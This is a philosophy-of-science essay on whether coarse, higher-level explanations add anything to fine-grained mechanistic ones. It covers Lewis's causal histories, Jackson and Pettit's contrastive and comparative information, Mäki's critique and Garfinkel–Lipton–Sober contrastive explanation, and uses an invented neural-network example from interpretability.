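# Contrastive and comparative explanation: whether higher-level accounts of a system add to mechanistic ones

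## Causal histories, possible worlds and levels of description

A single event can have several true explanations that differ in how much detail they give about the parts involved. Philosophers of science have long argued about how such explanations relate to one another, and in particular about whether a less detailed one can add anything to a full account of the process behind the event. The argument developed in discussions of minds and brains, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a version of it.

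Suppose a company uses a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many small arithmetic units ("neurons"), to pick the better of two answers to a question. The question is at what temperature water boils at sea level. One answer is "100 °C", and the other is a long, confident paragraph that arrives at 90 °C. The network picks the paragraph. An engineer could explain the mistake by listing what every neuron did: this one took the value 0.8, which raised the next one to 1.3, and so on up to the final choice. A colleague could explain it by saying that the network treats longer answers as better. Both may be right. The engineer's list contains far more detail, but anyone who wanted to predict the next mistake would probably ask for the colleague's explanation first. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit thought explanations like the colleague's offer more than convenience,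 and they distinguished information about what actually happened from information about what would have happened anyway.

### Explaining as giving information about causes

David Lewis argued in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which consists of all the event's causes and the connections between them. His example is a car crash. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car all contributed, and each had its own causes. The driver's reckless character, which had its roots in childhood, lay behind both his drinking and his worn tyre. Further back, the history includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. The history is also continuous, so there is always a further stage between the swerve and the skid. A single cause may also divide into smaller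 ones, as the baldness of the tyre divides into the baldness of its inner and outer halves. Lewis concluded that there is no one right way to divide up a causal history, though some ways are more natural than others.

Nobody could state all of this, so it matters that the thesis requires only some information. An explainer may name one cause, trace a chain of them, or describe only the general character of the process. An engineer can explain a machine's wobble as underdamped negative feedback, meaning that each correction overshoots, without knowing which part should be damping it. Lewis found a little information even in the old joke about the doctor who explains that opium brings sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor's remark rules out at least one story, in which opium is inert and merchants secretly give every user a real sleeping drug.

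By this standard the engineer's list and the colleague's sentence both explain the network's mistake. Lewis thought that choosing which explanation to give was like choosing how to report on any large and complicated structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram system. The report should be true, tell the listener something new about the part she cares about, and not overwhelm her with disorganized detail.

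He did, however, hold that more correct information is better than less, other things being equal, up to an unattainable limit where nothing true and relevant is left to add. If he is right, the colleague's sentence gives a small part of the information in a complete causal history, and its advantages are that it is short and well chosen. Anyone who thinks the sentence has another kind of advantage has to reject this ranking or find something explanatory that the complete history leaves out.

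### Possible worlds and counterfactuals

The missing element may be information about other ways things could have gone. Philosophers describe these alternatives as possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea through a woman named Anne at her desk. Her situation is part of the situation in her house, which is part of the situation in her city, and so on up to a situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. Each other complete way things might have gone is another possible world. Philosophers disagree about what these worlds are. Lewis held that other worlds are as real as ours, a view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* calls concrete modal realism. One can use possible worlds to keep track of alternatives without accepting that view.

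A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were so, usually something that is in fact false. Lewis's best-known example, which is the starting point of Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), is that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Lewis proposed that this claim is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds where they have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that permits. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives, *A* > *C* ("if *A* were the case, *C* would be the case") is true exactly when *C* holds in all the closest worlds in which *A* holds.

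Whether a counterfactual is true depends on which worlds count as closest. If someone had struck a dry match that was in fact never struck, it would have lit, because the closest worlds in which someone strikes it have oxygen in the room. If someone had struck it and the room had no oxygen, it would not have lit, because the added condition changes which worlds are relevant. Both claims are true, even though the second only adds a condition to the first.

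Which possible worlds count as close also depends on the conversation. W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in command during the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the topic is his brutality, or catapults if the topic is his choice of weapons. Likewise, the claim that the invented network "would have picked the paragraph anyway" may be true if one imagines different wording at the same length, and false if one imagines the paragraph cut to a line. A claim about what would have happened anyway is therefore incomplete until the speaker settles which alternatives she means.

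Counterfactuals are also closely related to causal claims. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a window while Billy ties his shoes. The window would not have shattered without Suzy's throw, but it would have shattered whether or not Billy tied his shoes. Lewis defined one event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have occurred, or would have been much less probable, without the second. He did not equate causation with this dependence. If Billy had been standing by with a second rock, ready to throw if Suzy didn't, the window would have broken whatever Suzy did, yet her throw would still have caused it to break. Lewis handled such cases by allowing a cause to be linked to its effect through a chain of dependence, and philosophers still disagree about this solution.

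On Lewis's view, a report of the actual causal history already involves counterfactual claims. The claim that the bald tyre helped to cause the crash, for example, is a claim about worlds in which the tyre had its tread. The distinction between information about what happened and information about what would have happened anyway must therefore rest on something other than whether a sentence mentions alternatives.

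### Levels, grain and how levels relate

The grain of a description is how much detail it gives about parts and steps. "The car left the road" is coarser than "the driver swerved, the tyre lost its grip, he braked and the skid got worse". A level is a way of describing a system using one set of properties. A banknote, for example, can be described as paper and ink or as ten pounds. The two are easy to confuse, but a description can become finer without changing level. "She paid ten pounds for two sandwiches" is more detailed than "she bought lunch", but both describe what happened in terms of buying and selling.

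"Level" has many other uses, and Craver, in *Levels*, suggests asking three questions about any of them: what kinds of item are on the levels, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. The answers differ between two common uses. In the first, the items are things, and parts sit below the whole, as cells sit below an organ. In the second, the items are descriptions, and one sits above another because it specifies less. "Vehicle" is more abstract than "red hatchback", but it does not name anything bigger. Craver is interested in the part-whole kind, which he calls levels of mechanisms. He distinguishes it from the levels of abstraction that the vision scientist David Marr made familiar, whose top level concerns what a system computes and why.

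The size of the thing described and the amount of detail in the description can vary independently. A complete parts list describes a whole car in very fine detail, while "one of the spark plugs is worn" describes a small part coarsely. The dispute between the engineer and the colleague is about abstraction, since both are talking about the same network. Someone who hears "higher-level explanation" as "explanation by bigger things" will mistake it for a dispute about whether wholes act on their parts.

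Two relations connect levels in this second sense. The first is supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. Her copy must match the original's arrangement of colours and shapes, because that arrangement supervenes on the physical details of the canvas. Its price can differ, because price depends partly on who painted the picture. Whether a property supervenes on the lower level therefore depends on what the lower-level description covers.

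The second relation is multiple realizability, in which different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. For example, computers that are built very differently can all copy a file, and Polger (2024) points out in *Multiple Realizability* that no single physical process takes place in all of them when they do. Water is not multiply realizable, because everything that is water is H₂O. Memory seems more like file copying, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on structures called mushroom bodies.

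It is still unclear how common the phenomenon is. In one well-known example, experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see. Sceptics replied that they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. If so, the rewired ferrets may have had neither the same ability as normal ferrets nor a very different neural basis for it.

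Supervenience means that each possible lower-level state of a system determines exactly one higher-level state, so the mapping from lower-level to higher-level states is a function. Multiple realizability means that this function is many-to-one. Different lower-level states can have the same higher-level state, so the higher-level state does not determine the lower-level one.

### Neural networks and three kinds of account

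A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … by a *weight*, adds up the results *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … and passes the total through a simple fixed rule. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Engineers arrange neurons in *layers*. The activations of each layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the network's output. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs come closer to what the engineers want. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The weights and the input together determine every activation, and so the output, apart from any randomness that engineers add on purpose. Researchers with access to the network can read any of these numbers and change it to see what happens, a freedom that researchers studying living brains don't have.

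Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the mechanisms by which a trained network works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) follow the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce or maintain some phenomenon. A mechanistic account of the invented network might identify forty neurons in an early layer that together track the number of words, and trace their effect on the final choice. A behavioural account only relates inputs to outputs, for example that the network picked the longer answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. A functional account describes what the system or one of its parts does without identifying the neurons involved, for example that the network estimates the length of each answer and counts it in the answer's favour.

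The colleague's sentence could be a behavioural or a functional description. It is behavioural if "treats longer answers as better" only summarises the network's past choices. It is functional if it means that the network responds to length itself. The functional claim could more easily be wrong, because the network might be responding to the number of commas, which tends to rise with length. Many different procedures can produce the same outputs, which is a common reason for looking inside a network.

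Even so, Williams and colleagues think it misleading to treat behavioural and mechanistic work as opposed, since researchers often learn what a component does by altering it and watching the behaviour change. They also point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat a biological neuron's firing as a simple step in one mechanism, then explain that step by the opening and closing of ion channels. A mechanistic account therefore need not be as detailed as possible, and the one with the forty neurons is already much coarser than the engineer's list.

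### If the mechanism fixes everything

The network's choice supervenes on its weights and its input, but whether the choice was wrong does not, because that also depends on the temperature at which water boils. Supervenience does not by itself settle whether a higher-level account of the choice can explain something that the complete list does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument, with an image borrowed from Saul Kripke, that once God has fixed the lower-level properties, she has no further work to do to bring about the higher-level ones. Philosophers dispute whether this shows that the higher-level properties are nothing over and above the lower-level ones. Even if it does, that is a conclusion about what exists, not about what each description can explain.

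A problem from Lewis is harder for the colleague to answer. Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies, while Milt is immune because he has dormant antibody-makers. They share the property of having something that protects them. Lewis thought this property "too disjunctive and too extrinsic" to cause anything, because it covers many different conditions and each man's own condition protects him. "Treats longer answers as better" looks like the same sort of property, since very different sets of weights could give it to a network. If the mechanism fixes the choice and the property in the colleague's sentence caused nothing, it is hard to see what someone who already had the engineer's list could learn from the sentence.

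## Information about what happened and about what would have happened anyway

Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, proposed an answer that applies to far more than machines. They argued that someone can know in detail how an event came about without knowing what else would have led to it. The engineer's list covers one choice on one occasion. The list alone doesn't show whether the network would still have picked the paragraph if the wording had been different and half the neurons had taken other values. The colleague's sentence gives at least a rough answer.

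"Ecumenism" usually means cooperation between churches that disagree. Jackson and Pettit used the word for the view that a coarse explanation and a fine explanation of the same event can both be good, and that neither has to replace the other.

### The preference for fine grain

Their opponents were Jon Elster and Michael Taylor, social theorists who wanted to explain large events such as revolutions by what individuals did and why. Elster wrote in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985) that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". Taylor wrote in 1988 that a good explanation should be, among other things, "as fine-grained as possible". Jackson and Pettit thought most people assume something like this, often without stating it.

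Elster also thought detail was useful for avoiding mistakes. It can reveal, for example, that two things which rise and fall together have no causal process connecting them. That is a good reason to look for detail, but Jackson and Pettit were arguing against the stronger claim that detail makes an explanation better in itself, even when there is no risk of a mistake.

An explanation can be fine-grained in two ways. Close grain means leaving no gaps in time. If an explanation of Lewis's car crash cites the swerve, adding the braking and the skid that came between the swerve and the impact gives it a closer grain. Small grain means describing smaller parts. Describing the tyre's inner and outer halves instead of the whole tyre gives an explanation a smaller grain. A historian's account that follows a government's decisions day by day but mentions nothing smaller than a ministry has close grain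 without small grain. If a doctor says that a virus entered one cell on Monday and the patient had a fever on Friday, the explanation has small grain but leaves a gap of four days.

### From causal histories to small grain

The argument that Jackson and Pettit attacked is about small grain. Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics who examined their paper in *Explanatory Ecumenism and Economics Imperialism* (2002), gives it in three steps:

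1. To explain an event is to give information about its causal history.
2. An explanation of smaller grain gives better information about the causal history.
3. So an explanation of smaller grain is a better explanation.

The first premise is Lewis's thesis, which he defended in *Causal Explanation* partly by arguing that no particular event has a non-causal explanation. One could attack this premise by finding an event that people explain without mentioning causes, but Jackson and Pettit accepted it.

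Jackson and Pettit also accepted that causal relations between large things supervene on causal relations between small ones, so that what the molecules do to one another and to the glass determines whether the boiling cracked the flask. Because of this concession, they could not defend coarse explanations by saying that boiling water has some power of its own beyond what the molecules do.

They rejected the second premise, which does not follow from supervenience. Even if the small parts fix everything else, a description of them can give little information about the outcome. Individual votes fix the result of an election, but someone who learns how thirty named people voted may have no idea who won. Only a complete description of the small parts would clearly avoid this problem, and nobody offers one when explaining a crash or a revolution.

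### Contrastive and comparative information

According to Jackson and Pettit, there are two kinds of information about causal histories, and the second premise looks plausible only to someone thinking of just one of them.

Someone who hears that a flask has cracked can think of many ways it might have happened. Someone may have dropped it, the glass may have had a flaw, or the water may have boiled. Each of these is a possible causal history. Contrastive information narrows down which of them is the actual one. Put formally, if *H* is the set of histories that are compatible with what she knows so far, a piece of contrastive information picks out a smaller set within *H* that still contains the actual history. The more histories it rules out, the more contrastive information it is. (Philosophers also apply the word "contrastive" to questions of the form "why this rather than that?", which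 are a separate matter.)

Comparative information describes what the actual history has in common with other histories that end the same way. It has the form "for every world *w* in a range of circumstances *C*, if condition *F* holds in *w*, then outcome *E* holds in *w*."

Contrastive information lets someone tell the actual world apart from other possible worlds, while comparative information lets them know which other possible worlds belong with it.

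The comparative claim does not by itself explain anything. "Flasks of this kind crack when water boils in them" is true even of flasks that nobody has ever heated. To explain a crack, one must add that the water in this flask did boil. This is contrastive information because it rules out histories in which the water stayed cold. So a coarse explanation normally contains both kinds of information.

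### The cracking flask

Jackson and Pettit's best-known example is a flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. A more detailed explanation is that a particular molecule struck a bond in the glass hard enough to break it. To see what each explanation leaves out, suppose that 1,000 molecules could reach a weak bond, and that each independently has a 1% chance of striking it hard enough to break it. (These numbers are invented, and real glass cracks for more complicated reasons.) The chance that no molecule breaks the bond is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the chance of a crack is about 0.99996.

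Suppose molecule 417 broke the bond. Removing it beforehand would have lowered the chance of a crack by less than one in a million, to 1 − 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.99996. On average ten molecules strike hard enough, so there are usually several others that could have broken the bond instead, like Billy's second rock. Cooling the water so that each molecule's chance of striking hard enough fell from 1% to 0.01% would have lowered the chance of a crack to about 0.095. Whether the flask cracked therefore depended far more on the temperature than on which molecule broke the bond.

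Someone who knows only what molecule 417 did cannot work this out. Suppose a second flask has thicker glass, so that each molecule has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of cracking it. Molecule 417 could still crack this flask by a fluke, and the description of its path and impact might be identical. But boiling water cracks flasks like this only about 1% of the time. The description would be true of both flasks, but the claim that such flasks crack when water boils in them is true only of the thin one, so the description does not entail the claim.

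The claim does not entail the story either. If two thin flasks crack, one because of molecule 417 and the other because of molecule 802, the claim about boiling holds for both of them and gives no hint of which molecule was responsible. This much is enough to refute the second premise as it stands. The person who moves from "the water boiled" to "molecule 417 struck the bond" has gained information of one kind and may have lost information of the other. (It is a harder question whether a complete account of every molecule would entail the claim about boiling.)

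Taken strictly, the comparative claim is false even for the thin flask, because about 43 in every million such flasks would survive. To make it true, we have to either leave those cases out of the range or weaken the claim to "in nearly all worlds in *C*". The weaker claim seems good enough for most explanations.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the molecules act independently. If either every molecule struck the bond or none did, the chance of a crack would be 1% instead of 99.996%. Explaining the crack by the boiling therefore relies on how the molecules behave as a group, even though the explanation never mentions them.

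Finally, it matters what the range holds fixed. In about 4 of every 10,000 such flasks, exactly one molecule strikes hard enough to crack the glass. Suppose that this happened, and the molecule was 417. Without it, the flask would not have cracked if every other molecule had kept its path, but it almost certainly would have if the others had taken different paths through equally hot water. "It would have cracked anyway" is therefore false over the narrow range and true over the wide one. Anyone who explains the crack by the boiling has the wide range in mind and should say so.

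### Unemployment and a cough

Jackson and Pettit's social example has much the same structure. Unemployment rises in a city, and so does crime. A fine-grained explanation would go through the new offenders one at a time. One man, for example, lost his job at a warehouse in March, fell behind with the rent, and broke into a shop in June. A coarse explanation cites the rise in unemployment. Someone who accepts the coarse explanation expects that crime would have risen even if the warehouse had kept this man and dismissed somebody else.

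This claim is less secure than the one about the flask, because people differ from one another in ways that molecules of water don't. Suppose that 10,000 people lose their jobs and 2% of them commit a theft they would not otherwise have committed, making 200 extra thefts. If the same firms had dismissed different members of the same workforce, the number would probably still have been close to 200. But if everyone dismissed had been a year from retirement, and only 0.1% of them had turned to theft, there would have been 10. The comparative claim therefore holds across one range of circumstances but not a slightly wider one, and a minister who relied on it would need to know which range the evidence supported.

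The man's unemployment may also be an earlier cause of the burglary, if losing his job made him resentful and the resentment led him to commit it. Someone who mentions his unemployment in that case is giving contrastive information about him. The comparative claim is that crime would have risen whichever members of the workforce had lost their jobs. Both claims can be true, and people often express both by saying that unemployment causes crime.

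In the third example, a conductor stops a concert in annoyance because someone coughed, and the person who coughed was John. "John coughed" gives more contrastive information, since it rules out histories in which Mary coughed instead. "Someone coughed" suggests a comparative claim, that the conductor would have stopped the concert no matter who had coughed.

Without molecule 417, the water would still have been boiling, but without John's cough, the hall would have been quiet and the concert would have gone on, unless somebody else was about to cough. So the outcome did depend on John, even though anybody's cough would have had the same effect. A comparative claim is about what happens wherever a condition holds, and it leaves open how easily the condition could have failed to hold. The phrase "it would have happened anyway" fits the flask but not the cough, because the boiling was sufficient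 for the outcome and could not easily have failed to occur.

This example also shows why a finer-grained explanation can be more informative in one way and less informative in another. Each explanation has two parts, a statement that some condition held and a general claim that connects the condition to the outcome. "John coughed" entails "someone coughed", so it is the stronger statement about what happened that evening. But the general claim about John is weaker, because a conductor who stops whenever anyone coughs also stops whenever John does, while one who stops whenever John coughs might not stop for anyone else. Making the condition more specific therefore strengthens the statement but weakens the general claim, and the second premise reflects only the first effect.

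It would be just as wrong to prefer coarse explanations in general. "Something happened that was enough to annoy the conductor" has the widest possible condition, but the general claim that goes with it is empty, since whatever is enough to annoy her annoys her. An explainer can say both that John coughed and that any cough would have annoyed her, which is better than saying only one of the two. None of this refutes Lewis's view that more correct information is better, other things being equal, but looking at smaller parts does not always provide more of it.

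### Smaller parts or more particular facts

Mäki's main objection is that the examples confuse the difference between micro and macro (facts about small parts and facts about the wholes they make up) with the difference between the particular and the general. "John coughed" and "someone coughed" are both about one person's cough, so they are at the same level and differ only in how particular they are.

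Filling in the steps that Jackson and Pettit skip shows that the other two examples combine both differences. The wording of those steps is invented.

| Example | Particular fact about a part | General fact about parts | Particular fact about the whole | General fact about the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | Molecule 417 struck the bond | Some molecule struck the bond | The water was at 100 °C | The water was very hot |
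| Crime | This man lost his job | Some warehouse workers lost their jobs | Unemployment rose from 5% to 8% | Unemployment rose |
| Cough | John coughed | Someone coughed | The noise in the hall reached 60 decibels | The audience was noisy |

In the flask and crime examples, Jackson and Pettit go straight from the first column of facts to the third or fourth, but the second column already contains much of the comparative information. "Wherever some molecule strikes the bond hard enough, the flask cracks" is a comparative claim about molecules. So is the description that produced the figure of 0.99996, with its 1,000 molecules and their independent chances of 1%. That description is entirely about molecules, though it doesn't name a particular one.

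Fagan (2013), in *Social mechanisms and explanatory pluralism*, finds that Elster's explanations share a general form, "if *C*, then always *E*" when they cite a law and "if *C*, then sometimes *E*" when they cite a mechanism. Elster thought that without a law or a mechanism we have only description and narrative. The philosopher Persson objected that this leaves no place for an account of how one particular event came about. Such an account isn't a law, because it includes no exceptionless generalization, and it isn't a mechanism in Elster's sense, because nothing about the specific case is indeterminate. Fagan thinks the objection holds if Elster believed that every explanation has that general form, though another commentator, Chuang, denies that it applies.

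If Fagan's reading is correct, Elster was defending general claims about individual people, such as that people who lose their jobs sometimes turn to theft, rather than lists of particular facts. Such a claim is fine-grained, in the sense that it is about small parts, and it is also comparative. Jackson and Pettit's argument works well against someone who thinks the best explanation of a crime wave is a list of what each person did, but it is much less clear that it works against Elster.

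Jackson and Pettit could reply that "John coughed" and "someone coughed" are at different levels after all. The *Introduction* to *Levels of Explanation* asks what puts two explanations at the same level, and the volume's contributors, who include List, Chirimuuta and Strevens, give different answers. If a description is at a higher level whenever it specifies less, then "someone coughed" is at a higher level than "John coughed". But this reply doesn't help much, because Elster and Taylor were recommending explanations in terms of individuals, and "someone coughed" is such an explanation under any definition of "level".

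A better reply uses another distinction that Mäki draws, between macro aggregates and macro structures. An aggregate is a sum of facts about the individual members of a group, such as the number of people out of work. A structure is the way the members are related. The philosopher Haslanger illustrates the difference with a treat that ends up in a gully. If the treat was inside a ball, the ball's shape helps explain where it went, since a treat inside a cube would very likely have ended up elsewhere. If she had instead thrown a handful of treats towards the gully, belonging to the handful would explain little or nothing about where this treat went, because its movement would not have depended on the others.

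Haslanger takes a social example from Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher grades a course on a curve. The teacher decides how many students will get each mark before anyone hands in work. If the best student had done worse, someone else would have received the top mark. Unemployment can work the same way. If 1,100 people apply for 1,000 jobs, at least 100 will stay out of work, whoever they are and however well they interview. Someone could study every applicant in detail, and generalize about them, without learning this.

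Structures therefore make a stronger case for explanations that cite wholes than the temperature of water does. The case isn't conclusive, because Elster could describe the shortage of jobs as a set of relations between individual applicants and individual employers. But he would have to include those relations, and a preference for smaller parts gives him no reason to. Describing cells instead of applicants would make the shortage harder to find.

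Other philosophers share the confusion that Mäki complained of in Jackson and Pettit. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that philosophers only appear to agree that abstract explanations are better, because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind. There are several possible reasons for thinking each kind a virtue, and he rejects some of them. An argument for leaving out John's name may therefore not support talking about audiences.

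### What the listener wants to know

Mäki also thought that, even if there are two kinds of information and neither replaces the other, only the purpose of an explanation could settle which kind it should give about a particular event. For example, an usher who wants to speak to the person who coughed needs to know that it was John, while a manager deciding whether to hand out cough sweets at the door needs to know that any cough would have stopped the concert.

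In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Angela Potochnik gives an example in which even the event and the causal process stay the same. A vervet monkey runs up a tree. If asked why, we could answer that another vervet made an alarm call. If asked why it didn't hide under the brush, we could answer that there was a snake nearby and not an eagle. If asked why it moved at all, when last time it had stayed still, we could answer that this call came from an adult, while the last came from a youngster whose calls the others could not yet trust. All three answers are true, and none is a more detailed version of another. Ranking them by level of detail would miss what makes each a good answer to its question.

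Many philosophers leave purpose out of their theories of explanation. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), this is true even of interventionists, who analyse causes by asking what would change if someone altered one variable from outside. They usually motivate their theory by pointing out how useful causal information is, but leave the user out of the theory. The paper describes a common attitude on which philosophers study the conventions of communication only to see past them, as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion. It also notes that psychologists of explanation have drawn a good deal on philosophy, while philosophers have been slower to draw on psychology.

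Jackson and Pettit's distinction still matters even if a good explanation is whatever the listener needs, because the listener's purpose doesn't decide which comparative claims are true. A laboratory manager may want to hear that thick flasks are as likely to crack as thin ones, perhaps because she has ordered only thin ones, but wanting this doesn't make it true. Her purpose does affect which claim she should ask about, and in particular which range of circumstances it should cover. If she only heats water to boiling, she needs a claim about boiling water in flasks of this make. If she also plans to heat oil, she needs a claim with a wider range, and the one about boiling water may be no use to her.

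### How much of the argument is left

The case against the second premise is sound. A partial account of small parts can leave out comparative information that a coarser explanation supplies, as the example of the two flasks shows. This refutes Elster's and Taylor's claims if they mean that detail about smaller parts always makes an explanation better in itself. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that such detail is better for some purposes, which Jackson and Pettit had no reason to deny.

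The positive half of their position is less well supported. They wanted to defend explanations that cite wholes, such as the temperature of the water and the rate of unemployment, but their examples mostly support explanations that cite general facts, which Mäki rightly distinguishes from wholes.

Mariam Thalos makes a broader criticism in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998). The social sciences, like psychology and biology, have to establish that they have a legitimate place alongside physics, which she regards as a metaphysical problem. She argues that Jackson and Pettit's account of structural explanations does not treat this problem in any importantly new way. The distinction between two kinds of information does not solve it, because someone could accept every claim about the flask and still insist that the molecules cause the outcome without any contribution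 from the temperature. Jackson and Pettit addressed that worry with a separate idea, program explanation, on which a property can matter to an outcome without producing it.

To show that facts about wholes provide comparative information of their own, one would need an example in which the second column of the table is empty or useless. The flask is not such an example, because "1,000 molecules, each with an independent 1% chance" describes the parts in general terms and provides all the comparative information that "the water was boiling" does. Copying a file is a more promising example. The parts of a machine that stores data as magnetic patches may have nothing in common with the parts of one that stores it as electric charge, except that both store and copy data. If every general description of the parts that covers both machines mentions copying, then one can't explain what would have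 happened on a different machine without mentioning copying.

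## Explaining why one thing happened rather than another

Most philosophers who write about "contrastive explanation" mean an answer to a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is something else that might have happened, as in "why did the flask crack rather than stay whole?". Jackson and Pettit's contrastive information, which narrows down how an event came about, is something different.

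### Willie Sutton and the priest

The more common sense goes back to Fred Dretske, who wrote about contrastive statements in 1972. Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel applied the idea to explanation in the early 1980s. One of van Fraassen's examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, shows how the answer depends on which word is stressed. If it is "Adam", a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If it is "apple", a good answer might be that the only alternative was pie and Adam was watching his diet.

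In Garfinkel's example, a prison priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "Well, that's where the money is." As Ylikoski (2001) explains in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of leading an honest life, but Sutton told him why he robbed banks rather than gas stations or grocery stores. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative the foil.

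Changing the foil can change the answer even when the fact stays the same. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* suggests that Sutton might have robbed a bank rather than a candy store because the bank had more money, and rather than a bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them. The weapons presumably don't explain why he chose the bank over the candy store.

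### Finding the difference

Every event has many causes, and most of them don't answer a given contrastive question. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposed that to explain why P rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning the events that led up to Q not happening. This condition is modeled on a controlled experiment, where an effect occurs in one of two cases and we look for an earlier difference between them.

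Lewis offered a rival account, which distinguished contrastive why-questions from plain ones. He asked, for example, why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. He thought a good explanation would cite a cause of his going to Monash that would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, had he gone there. The invitation from Monash meets this condition, but his wish to be among friends does not, because he had good friends in both places.

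Lipton considered a case in which Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, since it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton's own condition correctly rules it out as an explanation, because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

The condition is harder to apply when there is only one case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer whose history lacks a rise in temperature. Lipton acknowledged this problem, and he also left open what makes one event the counterpart of another. Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is obviously the wrong sort of absence, but a general rule that excludes it is hard to state.

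Sober gives another kind of counterexample. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, its bias explains both why it landed heads and why it didn't land tails. In 1986 Sober claimed that contrastive explanations always need a common cause like this, but he now thinks that was also a mistake. When one person robs a bank and another doesn't, the explanation is sometimes that they tossed a coin for the job and sometimes that the second person never thought of robbing a bank.

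His new condition covers both cases. X causally explains why P rather than Q if and only if:

1. X, P and not-Q are all true.
2. X adequately describes events or processes that caused P and also caused not-Q.
3. Prₓ(P) > Prₓ(Q), where Prₓ(P) is the probability that X gives to P.

A coin's fairness therefore can't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Paresis is a less obvious case. Only people with untreated syphilis develop this disease, and most of them don't. Suppose 10% of them do, and that Jones had syphilis but Smith did not. Jones's syphilis helps explain why he rather than Smith developed paresis, since Jones had a 10% chance of developing it and Smith had none. It does not explain why Jones developed paresis rather than staying free of it, since he had a 90% chance of staying free.

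Sober uses this condition to argue that deterministic theories have an advantage. Imagine drawing a ball 1,000 times from an urn whose balls are 20% green and 80% red, putting it back each time, and getting 205 green and 795 red. The mix of colours in the urn explains why each of the 795 was red rather than green. It doesn't explain why any of the 205 was green rather than red, although it explains why they were green rather than purple. A true deterministic account of each draw would explain all 1,000 results.

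The same holds for any finite list of outcomes to which both theories apply. The true deterministic theory explains every contrast between the actual outcome and the others on the list, and the true probabilistic theory often explains fewer. But the deterministic account of the urn may require 1,000 separate physical stories, while the probabilistic one takes a single sentence. Sober counts both detail and unification as virtues. Still, unlike the flask and cough examples, his argument supports fine-grained explanation by identifying a class of questions that only the detailed account can answer.

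### The fox and the rabbit

In another of Garfinkel's examples, a fox eats a rabbit. We could explain this by saying that there are a lot of foxes in the area, or that the rabbit came within reach of this particular fox. Which explanation is better depends on the foil. The size of the fox population seems to better explain why the rabbit was eaten rather than not eaten, because another fox would probably have caught it if this one hadn't. The path of this fox better explains why the rabbit was eaten here and now rather than an hour later, because there would have been just as many foxes an hour later.

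Suppose, for example, that there are 50 foxes, and each independently has a 5% chance of catching the rabbit during the season if no other fox gets there first. The chance that some fox eats it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Removing one fox leaves the chance at about 92%, while removing 45 reduces it to about 23%. But if the danger is spread evenly over a season of 2,000 hours, the chance that a fox eats the rabbit in any particular hour is at most about 0.13%, and almost the same in the next hour. Knowing the number of foxes therefore helps us a lot in predicting whether the rabbit will survive the season, but hardly at all in predicting the hour when it will be eaten.

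However, the foil alone does not determine the level of explanation. A sufficiently detailed description of the fox's path makes the rabbit's death certain, so it also meets Sober's condition for explaining "eaten rather than not eaten". He suggests that Prₓ(P) − Prₓ(Q) is a natural measure of how well X explains a contrast. On this measure, the path scores 1 and the population about 0.85, so the more detailed explanation does better even on the question that was supposed to favour the population.

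To get Garfinkel's result, we need to add that an explanation should cite something the outcome depended on. Ylikoski makes this a requirement. He thinks a factor does not explain an effect if changing the factor would make no difference to the effect. Changing the fox's path would change when the rabbit died, but probably not whether it survived the season. The foil and the requirement together therefore make the fox population the better answer to the broad question. Someone who rejects the requirement, perhaps because this fox did in fact eat this rabbit, can accept everything Garfinkel says about foils and still prefer the fox's path as the explanation.

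A foil can help even someone who already has a detailed explanation. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full explanation, in which the laws of nature and a set of conditions entail the smoke. Many of those conditions are also needed for the car to run, so removing one might only stop the engine. He is much more likely to learn what to repair from an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

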